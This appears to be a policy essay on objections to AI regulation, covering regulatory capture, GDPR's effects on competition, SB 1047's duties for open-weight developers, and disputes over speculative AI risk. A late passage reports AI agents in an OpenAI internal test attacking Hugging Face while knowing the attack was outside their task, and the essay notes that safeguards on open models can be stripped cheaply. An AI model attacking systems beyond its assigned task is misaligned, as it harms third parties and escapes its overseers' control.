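Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control* (2026) quotes Joe Lonsdale's warning at a Reuters event in September about "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy". He was criticising people close to OpenAI and Anthropic who fund outside groups that campaign for stricter rules. Lonsdale is an investor in Anthropic and says he is proud of it, so he would profit if those rules entrenched the company. This makes his criticism harder to dismiss as self-interest, although his firm also backs other technology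 companies.

Critics on the left, such as the AI Now Institute, are also suspicious of company influence but want tougher public rules. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

The two camps disagree about whether government can resist the companies. If Stigler is right that industries nearly always control their regulators, a more powerful agency is more useful to the companies, and the left-wing remedy makes things worse. If industry influence is strong but beatable, as the history of trucking suggests, it makes sense to strengthen the agency's independence and budget. Companies would still have influence without regulation, because they would set their own safety standards.

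What the leading AI companies have actually lobbied for is a separate factual question. The theory only predicts that they will have a motive.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best measurements of these effects come from economists' studies of how the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected competition in several markets. The law, which took effect in May 2018, has little to do with AI safety. It restricts how organisations use personal data, applies to firms around the world that serve Europeans, and allows fines of up to 4% of a firm's global revenue.

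Websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, host videos or count visitors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the average site had cut its vendors from about 14.5 to 12.5, or roughly 15%. Most of the drop came within two days of the deadline, which makes other causes unlikely.

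The sites mostly kept the large vendors. Johnson and colleagues measured market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. The index rose by 17%, from 146 to 171. In advertising it rose by 25%, from 348 to 436. When a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and dropped one, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. Among vendors other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell by 6%.

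By the end of 2018, the overall number of vendors and the overall index were both within 1% of their old levels. Advertising still had about 6% fewer vendors per site and an index about 6% higher. Johnson and colleagues are cautious about these later figures because vendor use was already growing before the law and they had no unaffected group of websites for comparison.

The recovery may have happened because small vendors learned to comply and won their customers back, or because websites stopped worrying about fines, since regulators issued none in this industry until the end of 2020. The second explanation better fits the fact that the effect lasted longest in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. A strictly enforced law might therefore have a more lasting effect than GDPR did in its first seven months.

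The websites in the study chose their own vendors, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that they may have preferred large ones because these offered a better product or less legal risk. A small vendor can lose customers this way even if it complies perfectly or the law exempts it. An AI start-up that sells to banks could have the same problem if the banks are liable for what its model does.

GDPR also created business for vendors that help websites comply with privacy law. Websites' use of these vendors more than doubled, but from a small base of about one vendor for every sixty sites.

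### Apps and venture capital

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues reported a much larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%. Using a model of what users would have chosen, they estimated that the loss of new apps would eventually reduce the value consumers get from apps by 32%.

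The departing apps had few users, so their loss did little direct harm. Janßen and colleagues were more concerned about apps that never appeared. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the number of new apps overall, so the law had apparently deterred future successes along with failures. Higher costs would deter only the failures if developers could predict which apps would succeed.

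Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group. In December 2017 Google had announced that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and it then began its store's first large removal of outdated apps. Apple had already been removing old apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law, much the same as before. Less than 18% of revenue in Google's store came from Europe, so it would be odd if a European law had caused the removal of a third of its apps.

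This is a strong reply to the claim about departures but a weaker one to the claim about new apps. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps had also halved in Apple's store by late 2018, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. However, the decline began in both stores before the law took effect, so developers were either anticipating the law or responding to something else that affected both. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch a finished app because of the law's requirements and costs. This is evidence that the law reduced the number of new apps, but by much less than 47%.

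Investment in start-ups also seems to have shifted away from Europe. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares how deals for European and American start-ups changed after May 2018, assuming that both would otherwise have followed the same trend. European deals led by American investors fell by about 21% relative to American deals, and the money invested in them fell by 13%. The effects were larger for new companies and for those that work with data. For European investors, the estimated falls were 13% and 4.5%, too small to distinguish from chance.

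*Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), NBER's summary of the study, reports that it covered 97,717 deals and estimates the lost American investment at about $1.6 billion a year. The Data Catalyst Institute supported two of the study's four economists. The decline eased over time, and some American investors returned as junior partners in deals led by Europeans. Jia and colleagues attribute the decline partly to uncertainty about what counted as compliance. A vague law can therefore discourage investment in newcomers before anyone is fined, and legislators in a hurry are more likely to write vague laws.

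The studies are good evidence that a broad technology law can favour large firms and discourage new ones, at least for a while, but they give only weak evidence of how large or lasting the effect is. They also measure drawbacks, and a law that has them may still be worth having if it protects people enough.

### A market that regulation opened

Public rules have also helped newcomers. In the 1970s MCI, a young company, tried to compete with AT&T in selling long-distance calls in the United States, but it needed AT&T's local lines to reach its customers. In 1983 a court found AT&T liable for raising the costs of new long-distance companies, and *Exclusion and Antitrust* uses the case as an example of illegal exclusion. The government's own antitrust suit led to AT&T's break-up in 1984, and the new local companies had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their lines. AT&T's share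 of the long-distance market fell from about 90% in 1984 to about 50% by the mid-1990s.

These rules opened the market because they gave newcomers access to something that only the incumbent had. A comparable rule in AI might guarantee small developers access to computing power on fair terms, or stop a cloud company from favouring its own models. Safety tests and disclosure duties give newcomers no such access. The case shows that regulation does not always protect incumbents, but it is no reason to expect that a safety law will help their rivals.

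### How far the evidence carries over to frontier AI

App and website markets are cheap to enter. Google charged developers a single $25 fee to register, according to the University of Oxford reply, so complying with GDPR could easily be a small app's largest cost. Frontier AI is far more expensive to enter. If a company has to spend $1 billion a year on training and running its models to compete at all, a $2 million audit adds 0.2% to that, which will not put off an investor who is prepared to risk $1 billion.

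Simple fixed costs are therefore a weak objection to audits and reports that apply only to frontier developers. They are a stronger objection to laws that also cover small companies that adapt someone else's model or build products on it. Like app developers, those companies can start with little money, so the findings on new apps are more relevant to them than to frontier developers.

Other parts of the objection still apply when training costs are high, and some get stronger. A delay is more expensive for a company that has borrowed or raised a lot of money to train a model that will soon be out of date. The results on venture capital may also apply, since a challenger to OpenAI or Google needs outside investors, who dislike legal uncertainty. An incumbent with profits from search or advertising can pay for a delay itself.

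Capture also becomes easier, because Stigler's theory depends on small groups organising better than large ones, and there are only a few frontier companies. Salop and Scheffman add that a cost that falls equally on every firm can raise the whole industry's profits. This requires that barriers already protect the industry, that customers keep buying at higher prices, and that the cost of one more unit rises by more than the average cost. So a rule that OpenAI or Anthropic had to obey would not necessarily hurt them.

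High training costs may not last either. If developers find much cheaper ways to train capable models, a compliance cost that is trivial today could become one of the main obstacles to entry. A law that sets fixed requirements now would then protect incumbents more each year, unless legislators revise it.

### When a safety rule drives firms out

How strict a rule is may matter more than whether there is one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safer, then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Accidents cost them money, and each extra unit of safety work prevents fewer accidents than the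 last.

Without regulation, the provider may spend too little on safety, because its spending helps every business that uses the model but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through negotiation. A minimum standard for the businesses changes nothing if they would have met it anyway. A higher standard increases spending on safety, unless it is so high that the model is no longer worth using. An overly strict standard for the provider can drive it out of the market.

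A hypothetical example shows where that point lies. Suppose AI saves a business $50 million a year and the provider does no extra safety work. Each unit of safety work costs $1 million, and accidents cost $100 million divided by the number of units. Without a rule, the business would choose 10 units. Accidents and safety work would then cost $10 million each, leaving $30 million for the business and the provider to share. A standard of 20 units would leave $25 million, and a standard of 40 would leave $7.5 million. At 50 units, the business would lose $2 million a year by using AI, so it would stop using it.

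In this example, doubling the safety level uses up a sixth of the gain, and multiplying it by five uses up all of it. A moderate rule is therefore compatible with a healthy market, and more valuable AI systems can remain viable under stricter rules. In Tsoy's model, fines for accidents also increase safety spending and reduce profits. Subsidies for safety work avoid the loss of profits, but taxpayers pay for them.

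The results depend on the assumptions. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, which had only one business, a weak safety rule could reduce spending on safety. Tsoy does not find this and attributes the difference to how the two models treat costs, competition and bargaining. Tsoy also assumes that the regulator enforces the rule perfectly and that all the businesses are alike.

The most important omission is catastrophic risk. Tsoy considers accidents such as bad legal advice from a chatbot, which mostly hurt the business that deployed it. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a rule that drove it off the market might be working as intended, even if every company involved lost money.

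A model with only one provider also can't show which company would leave the market first. If there were two providers and the challenger earned less per customer than the leader, a rising standard would make the challenger unprofitable while the leader could still afford to comply.

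## The objection that regulation burdens open-weight developers

Compliance costs can make a challenger unprofitable, but a developer that publishes its model's weights may be unable to obey some rules at any price. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a Stanford policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), makes this argument about laws that don't mention open models. A duty that applies to everyone can still weigh more on open developers because, unlike companies that host their models, they don't control them after release.

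Release is a matter of degree. A company can keep a model to itself, offer it through a website, let customers' software connect to it, or let customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). The model stays on computers the company chooses unless the company publishes the weights.

### Five duties

A company can shut down a hosted model by switching off the servers, but an open-weight developer can stop only the copies that it runs itself. The weights are a file of numbers, and a user who wants to keep running them can remove any off-switch that came with the file.

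An open-weight developer also has no technical way to monitor how people use its model, because a downloaded copy need not send anything back. A company that hosts its model can log requests, block suspicious ones and close accounts. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of voice-cloning tools, whose providers can require a credit card and trace a fake recording to the customer who made it. An open-weight developer can write restrictions into the licence, but criminals will ignore them. A duty to label AI-generated text has a similar weakness, because the hidden marks in the text do not survive changes to the model.

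Another technical obstacle is that an open-weight developer cannot withdraw a dangerous model from people who already have copies. A government, however, has options that the developer lacks. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after release if officials apply them at the right chokepoints.

Responsibility for derivative models, which other people make by modifying the original, is mainly a legal and financial problem. A court can order an open-weight developer to pay for harm caused by someone else's modified copy, even though the developer cannot inspect that copy. Suppose lawsuits are expected to cost $20 million a year for a model that answers a billion requests a year. A company that hosts the model can recover the money by adding two cents to the price of each request, but an open-weight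 developer cannot charge for requests that run on other people's computers.

Open and closed developers can both test a model before release, but they have to certify different things. A closed developer tests the model together with its filters, and can tighten the filters later if it missed something. An open developer has to account for how users might modify the model. It can fine-tune the model for harmful purposes and see how harmful the result is, but this covers only the methods known at the time. The obstacle is mostly technical, since nobody can test every possible modification, but it is also financial, because an audit costs money even if the model earns none.

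### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, to set such duties for the largest models. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds but not the dollar amounts.

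No model had reached the bill's size limit when the legislature debated it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an official analysis from June, put the most advanced models at about a tenth of that limit. The bill would therefore have covered no existing open-weight models, only future ones.

Before training a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, it also had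 to hire an independent auditor every year.

The standard of liability was reasonable care, which courts already use in ordinary injury cases. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million limit, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one. A court could also award damages.

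The developer's duty of care extended to derivative models, which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and some fine-tuned copies. Someone whose fine-tuning exceeded both limits became the developer of a new covered model, with duties of their own.

The final definition of a derivative seems to contain a drafting error. It includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, only copies whose fine-tuning cost between $10 million and $30 million qualify, and almost all fine-tuning costs far less. A court might still have held the original developer responsible, because the safety protocol had to address later modifications and the original model could have "materially enabled" the harm.

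### The dispute over the shutdown duty

Open-source critics objected early to California's SB 1047. Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, compared an AI model to a word processor or a calculator, whose maker cannot ensure that nobody uses it for harm. Howard, who runs an AI laboratory, argued that if the makers of general-purpose tools are liable, "such tools can not be created at all, except by big businesses". The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and other companies that release or build on open models, objected to the bill's shutdown duty in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, pointing out that developers have no control over a model once a third party has downloaded it.

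In June, the Assembly committee changed the definition of a shutdown to exclude derivative models beyond the developer's control. In its analysis, the committee told the open-source community to "rest easy". But the new definition still included "a covered model" without qualification, which could be read to include a copy on someone else's computer.

In August, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024) that the "kill switch" would devastate open-source development. She expected programmers to avoid building on models that someone might later delete, and feared that students would lose access to models they study. Bengio replied in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024) that the shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's control, and that this exception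 was meant to let open-source developers comply. Wiener's office had helped to arrange Bengio's article.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) says Li's reading is harder to dismiss than several other criticisms of the bill because the wording was ambiguous. The final text removed the ambiguity by limiting the duty to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". Some critics still repeated the objection. After the veto, *Innovation Can't Win*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the kill switch as a problem for open-weight models.

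### What the August amendments changed

Wiener amended the bill again in August 2024. Calvin explains the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The table compares the main objections from open developers with the final text.

| Objection | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can shut down a downloaded copy | Shutdown covers only models the developer controls | Met |
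| People who adapt a model will owe duties | Fine-tuning that costs less than $10 million creates none | Met |
| Developers cannot guarantee safety | "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance" | Partly met |
| Developers will pay for what strangers do | The developer's model must have caused or "materially enabled" the harm | Partly met |
| The law should regulate uses, not models | No change | Not met |

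The $10 million limit was permanent, so no agency could later extend the bill to hobbyists or small firms. The amendments also dropped model deletion as an explicit remedy, a concern raised in Li's article. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports Wiener's view that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening the open ecosystem. Wiener admitted that the changes did "not reflect 100% of the changes requested by all stakeholders", according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

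Limiting penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk helped closed companies as much as open ones. Brookings says that Anthropic asked for this change and that it made the bill much less protective.

### What remained

The most serious remaining problem was responsibility for other people's modifications. Under the June version, the original developer was responsible for a model until someone else fine-tuned it with nearly a third as much computing power as the original training. The Assembly committee itself wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". According to leaked figures, which may be unreliable, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI had said that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, 65 million times fewer, could begin to change a model's behaviour.

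The August amendments did not close this gap. According to Brookings, someone could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The bill put no duties on anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning. The original developer would have had to show that releasing such an easily modified model was reasonable, and nobody knew what a jury would decide. A cautious company might have kept a harmless model closed to avoid that uncertainty.

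Supporters answered that this responsibility was necessary. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that open models in effect have no rules if a developer stops being responsible as soon as anyone fine-tunes its model. The developer, he reasoned, could add safeguards that anyone can trivially undo. Bengio gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to make child sexual abuse images. The developer's terms forbade this, but nobody could recall the model. Bengio accepted that compliance would be demanding for much more advanced open models.

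They also argued that the bill added little new liability. Calvin told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the common law has no rule that "if the harm is caused by a computer, then you're off the hook". If that is right, an open-weight developer who carelessly releases a dangerous model could already lose a lawsuit. But the bill added audits, penalties and a ban on release, so it would still have increased the burden on developers.

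Howard's calculator analogy is weakest for the harms the bill covered. A calculator gives a would-be bomber very little help, and under the final text a developer was responsible only if its model materially enabled the harm. The analogy works better against a law that makes developers liable for every fraud or insult their models help someone write.

After the veto, Andrew Ng wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that open source had come "closer to taking a major blow than many people realize". This is plausible for a future open model close to having dangerous capabilities, but much less so for students and small firms, because the final bill left them free to use and adapt existing models.

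### The case for openness

The burden matters because open models have benefits that hosted ones cannot fully match. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues trace the benefits and risks of open models to the same properties. Developers cannot switch off a downloaded model or monitor how it is used, so users can rely on keeping it and working in private.

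Researchers can store a fixed copy of an open model, repeat an experiment on it years later and examine its internal workings, whereas a provider can change or retire a hosted model halfway through a study. Independent researchers can also look for security flaws without asking the developer's permission. But they seldom get everything they need to reproduce a model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

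Local control matters most to organisations with confidential data. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. The hospital also keeps the model if the developer goes bankrupt or a government orders the developer to cut off access, as the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to do in June 2026. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists privacy, control and cost among the reasons people choose open models.

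Open weights tend to lower prices because many companies can host the same model and compete for its users. Mozilla found that in September 2026 the best open model was three points behind the best closed model on one widely used index and cost 60% as much. Mozilla makes open-source software and campaigns for open AI, so it has an interest in a comparison that favours open models.

In July Mozilla estimated that open models accounted for about a third of real-world AI use but only 4% of revenue. On those figures, closed models earned about twelve times as much for the same use. Some of the difference is probably money that users save, and some may come from closed models doing more valuable work. The small revenue share also means that developers of open models have little income to pay for audits or lawsuits.

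Open models also help newcomers compete, since a start-up can build a product on one without spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. A rule that discourages developers from releasing them could therefore entrench incumbents even if it exempts every start-up, because start-ups would have to pay the leading companies for access to their models.

The evidence on access outside rich countries consists mostly of examples. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. These cases show that open models can serve people whom large companies neglect, but they don't show how many people benefit. They also involve small or specialised models that a rule for frontier developers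 would probably not cover directly.

### How many people use open-weight models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026 these models had 2.04 billion downloads, six times the total a year earlier. Chinese models had 1.15 billion, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. The Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba had 942 million, almost twice as many as Meta's Llama. Lambert and Brand want more investment in open models, but their counts come from public data.

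Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. Automated systems download the same model repeatedly, which inflates the count, while a company may download a model once and serve it to millions of people. The totals also depend on which models a study counts. Hugging Face (2026) puts the Chinese share of the past year's downloads at 41%, while Lambert and Brand put the Chinese share of cumulative downloads at 56%. Hugging Face counts many more kinds of model, including those from individuals and groups with no clear home country. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) studied 851,000 models and found that such independent developers had taken much of the share that Google, Meta and OpenAI once held.

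Surveys give a better idea of who uses the models at work. The research firm SlashData worked with Mozilla to survey developers in May 2026. Among those adding AI to their applications, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. 51% of open-model users ran them in finished products, compared with 63% of closed-model users. So about 40% of these developers had an open model in a finished product, and about 45% had a closed one. Large firms were especially likely to use closed models in production, while the use of open models in production hardly varied with firm size.

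Scientists use open models heavily too. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles and used software to identify about 157,000 in which researchers had studied or used language models. In the first half of 2026, 44% of the articles that used only one family of models used an open-weight family. These articles reflect researchers' preferences better than those that compared several families.

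Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote about a quarter of the 2026 papers but accounted for 44% of the growth in open-model use since 2023. Dunivin estimates that they had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open model, after accounting for differences such as research field. Chinese models made up about 60% of the open models chosen in the single-family papers. Dunivin therefore warns against treating the trend as a general commitment to open science. Price, quality and local availability may explain it as well.

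Most of this use involves models far smaller than SB 1047 would have covered. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) accounted for about three-quarters of downloads. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 10 billion parameters would need about 1.7 quadrillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, more than a hundred times the leaked figure for GPT-4. The indirect effect could be larger, because developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones (distillation), and small models might improve more slowly if large open models disappeared.

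### Rules that name open models and rules that do not

Some laws address open models explicitly, either to restrict them or, like the EU's AI Act, to partially exempt them. A law can also burden open-weight developers without mentioning them, by requiring something only a closed company can do, such as switching off every copy of a model. The AI Alliance objected to SB 1047 on these grounds, saying the bill was "not targeting open-source development specifically" but would affect it dramatically. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while supporting rules that open models could not meet. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, so it would gain from such rules whatever its reasons for supporting them.

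Legislators can avoid burdening open-weight developers by accident if they limit duties to what a developer controls, as SB 1047 eventually did for shutdowns. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents also suited open developers, because the 72 hours began only when the developer learned of the incident or had good reason to believe it had happened. Naming open models in a law raises other difficulties, because release is a matter of degree. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a hostile group could use published data and code to train a harmful model even if nobody had released the weights.

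A rule that open developers cannot satisfy is sometimes justified. Requiring developers to monitor every use in order to reduce spam would sacrifice the benefits of open models for a small gain in safety. But if a model could help someone kill thousands of people, the inability to withdraw it is part of the danger, and the law's purpose may be to forbid its release. Legislators who intend to forbid release should say so in the bill, so that opponents can dispute the danger itself.

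## The objection that regulation rests on speculation

A law that forbids the release of a dangerous model depends on a prediction, since nobody has yet used one to kill thousands of people. Critics call such predictions speculation, and they may mean any of four things:

- Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are unreliable.
- Even a correct forecast of ability does not tell anyone how much harm will follow.
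- Probabilities of a catastrophe have no sound basis.
- Attention to future dangers distracts from harms that AI is already causing.

The fullest version of the objection comes from Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there. Kapoor is also a fellow at Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI. The two argue mainly about harm and probabilities, and are less sceptical of capability forecasts than many other critics.

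### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio but disagrees with their fears about AI. In Seoul in October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction. He argued that AI improves gradually in many separate fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and rule people, as Park (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24. LeCun also said that current AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. This exception is large because building better AI consists mainly of mathematics and software. His new company, AMI Labs, is working on an alternative to language models, so he benefits if investors think language models are limited.

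In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that it is "many, many key technical innovations away". But if nobody knows how to build it, nobody can know how far away it is, so Newport's estimate is also a forecast.

Some of the most direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR, which estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with code, with "substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, commissioned the report and removed the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help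 competitors. Without that evidence, outsiders cannot properly check the estimate, which is as much a reason to want disclosure as to doubt the estimate.

Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that several steps lie between AI doing more of the work and an intelligence explosion, and that success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, but these companies still need programmers and release products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users remains unclear.

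He and Kapoor nevertheless think some capability forecasts are worth making. In 2024 they agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, that AI would reach "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They did so because Metaculus had defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. People can build up a record of predicting such milestones, and the accuracy of those predictions can be measured. But they doubted that passing the exams would mean much.

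### From ability to harm

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, develops this doubt. The paper counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. It separates four processes. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use through society. A sudden advance in invention need not speed up the other three.

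Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors had little effect on productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only when they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. AI use also looked less dramatic when measured by time spent. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours.

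Safety concerns slow adoption further. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to learn from such failures and to hand important decisions to AI slowly.

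This is good evidence about jobs and economic growth in the early years, but weaker evidence about the long run. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

Slow diffusion also offers little protection against criminals, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. Software that finds security flaws has outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download it. Defenders gained from it because they had better access to their own systems and could fix the flaws. They concede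 that AI might upset this balance again, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

The attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with *AI as Normal Technology*, which treats deployment, rather than development, as the main source of risk. The paper also predicts that a system which misbehaves in a minor task will face "immediate shutdown and redesign". The July attack came out of an internal test, not a deployment, and OpenAI paused that test for only two days.

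LeCun blames the company. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". METR's findings contradict this, since the agents knew that the attack was outside their task. His claim that their test environments were "leaky and horribly designed" is plausible. But if a leading company failed to prevent an attack that was "totally preventable", as LeCun says, that supports a security standard for such tests.

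### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on numbers like Christiano's estimate of the chance of a takeover. They consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events. An insurer predicts a driver's accidents from the records of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. The choice of reference class matters here, but perhaps changes the answer by only 20%. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligence or keep control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight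 reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, expects that counting the deaths AI has already caused would give a very low figure, but one that describes current AI rather than the future systems people fear.

Another way to estimate the risk of an unprecedented event is to calculate it from a theory. Nobody has watched a giant asteroid hit the Earth, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how the frequency falls as the size rises. Researchers can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers estimate when AI will match people by comparing computing power with the number of calculations a brain performs, but this involves much shakier assumptions and does not address loss of control.

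What remains is personal judgement, and judgements differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records tried to persuade each other. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
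| Skilled forecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. Their written reasons were mostly common stories about superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments can't simply trust the forecasters with the best records, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes people who overestimate the probability of rare events. They imagine a forecaster, F, who knows the true probability of every event, and a second, G, who also knows it but never gives an answer below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened.

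Let *ε* be the lowest probability G gives, here 0.01. F has an advantage only on questions where the true probability is below *ε*. These make up a share *ε* of all questions, and F's advantage on them averages around *ε*, so its lead over all questions is around *ε*². Luck affects the scores far more than this lead does, so it takes around 1/*ε*⁴ forecasts, or 100 million, to be confident of detecting F's lead.

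That number is so large partly because F and G answer different questions, whereas in a tournament they would answer the same ones. Suppose both forecast 1,000 events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1%. G's answers imply that ten of the events will happen, but on average only five will, and F gets the better score more than nine times in ten. So a tournament can identify people who exaggerate the probability of rare events if it includes enough questions about them. But the reference class problem remains, because skill at predicting other rare events may not carry over to predicting extinction.

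Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The suspicions are reasonable, but they don't show how large the bias is.

Their argument is also political. They do not object to such forecasts as academic work or as advice to companies, but they hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans open-weight models has to justify the ban to the people who benefit from them, and "an expert thinks the chance is 10%" is a poor justification if the expert cannot explain the number.

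### Resilience instead of restriction

*AI as Normal Technology* opposes what it calls nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences and bans on open weights. It predicts that enforcement would become more intrusive each year, because the knowledge needed to build models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. It also argues that restrictions would leave many products dependent on a few models. A flaw in one model could then affect every product built on it, much as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

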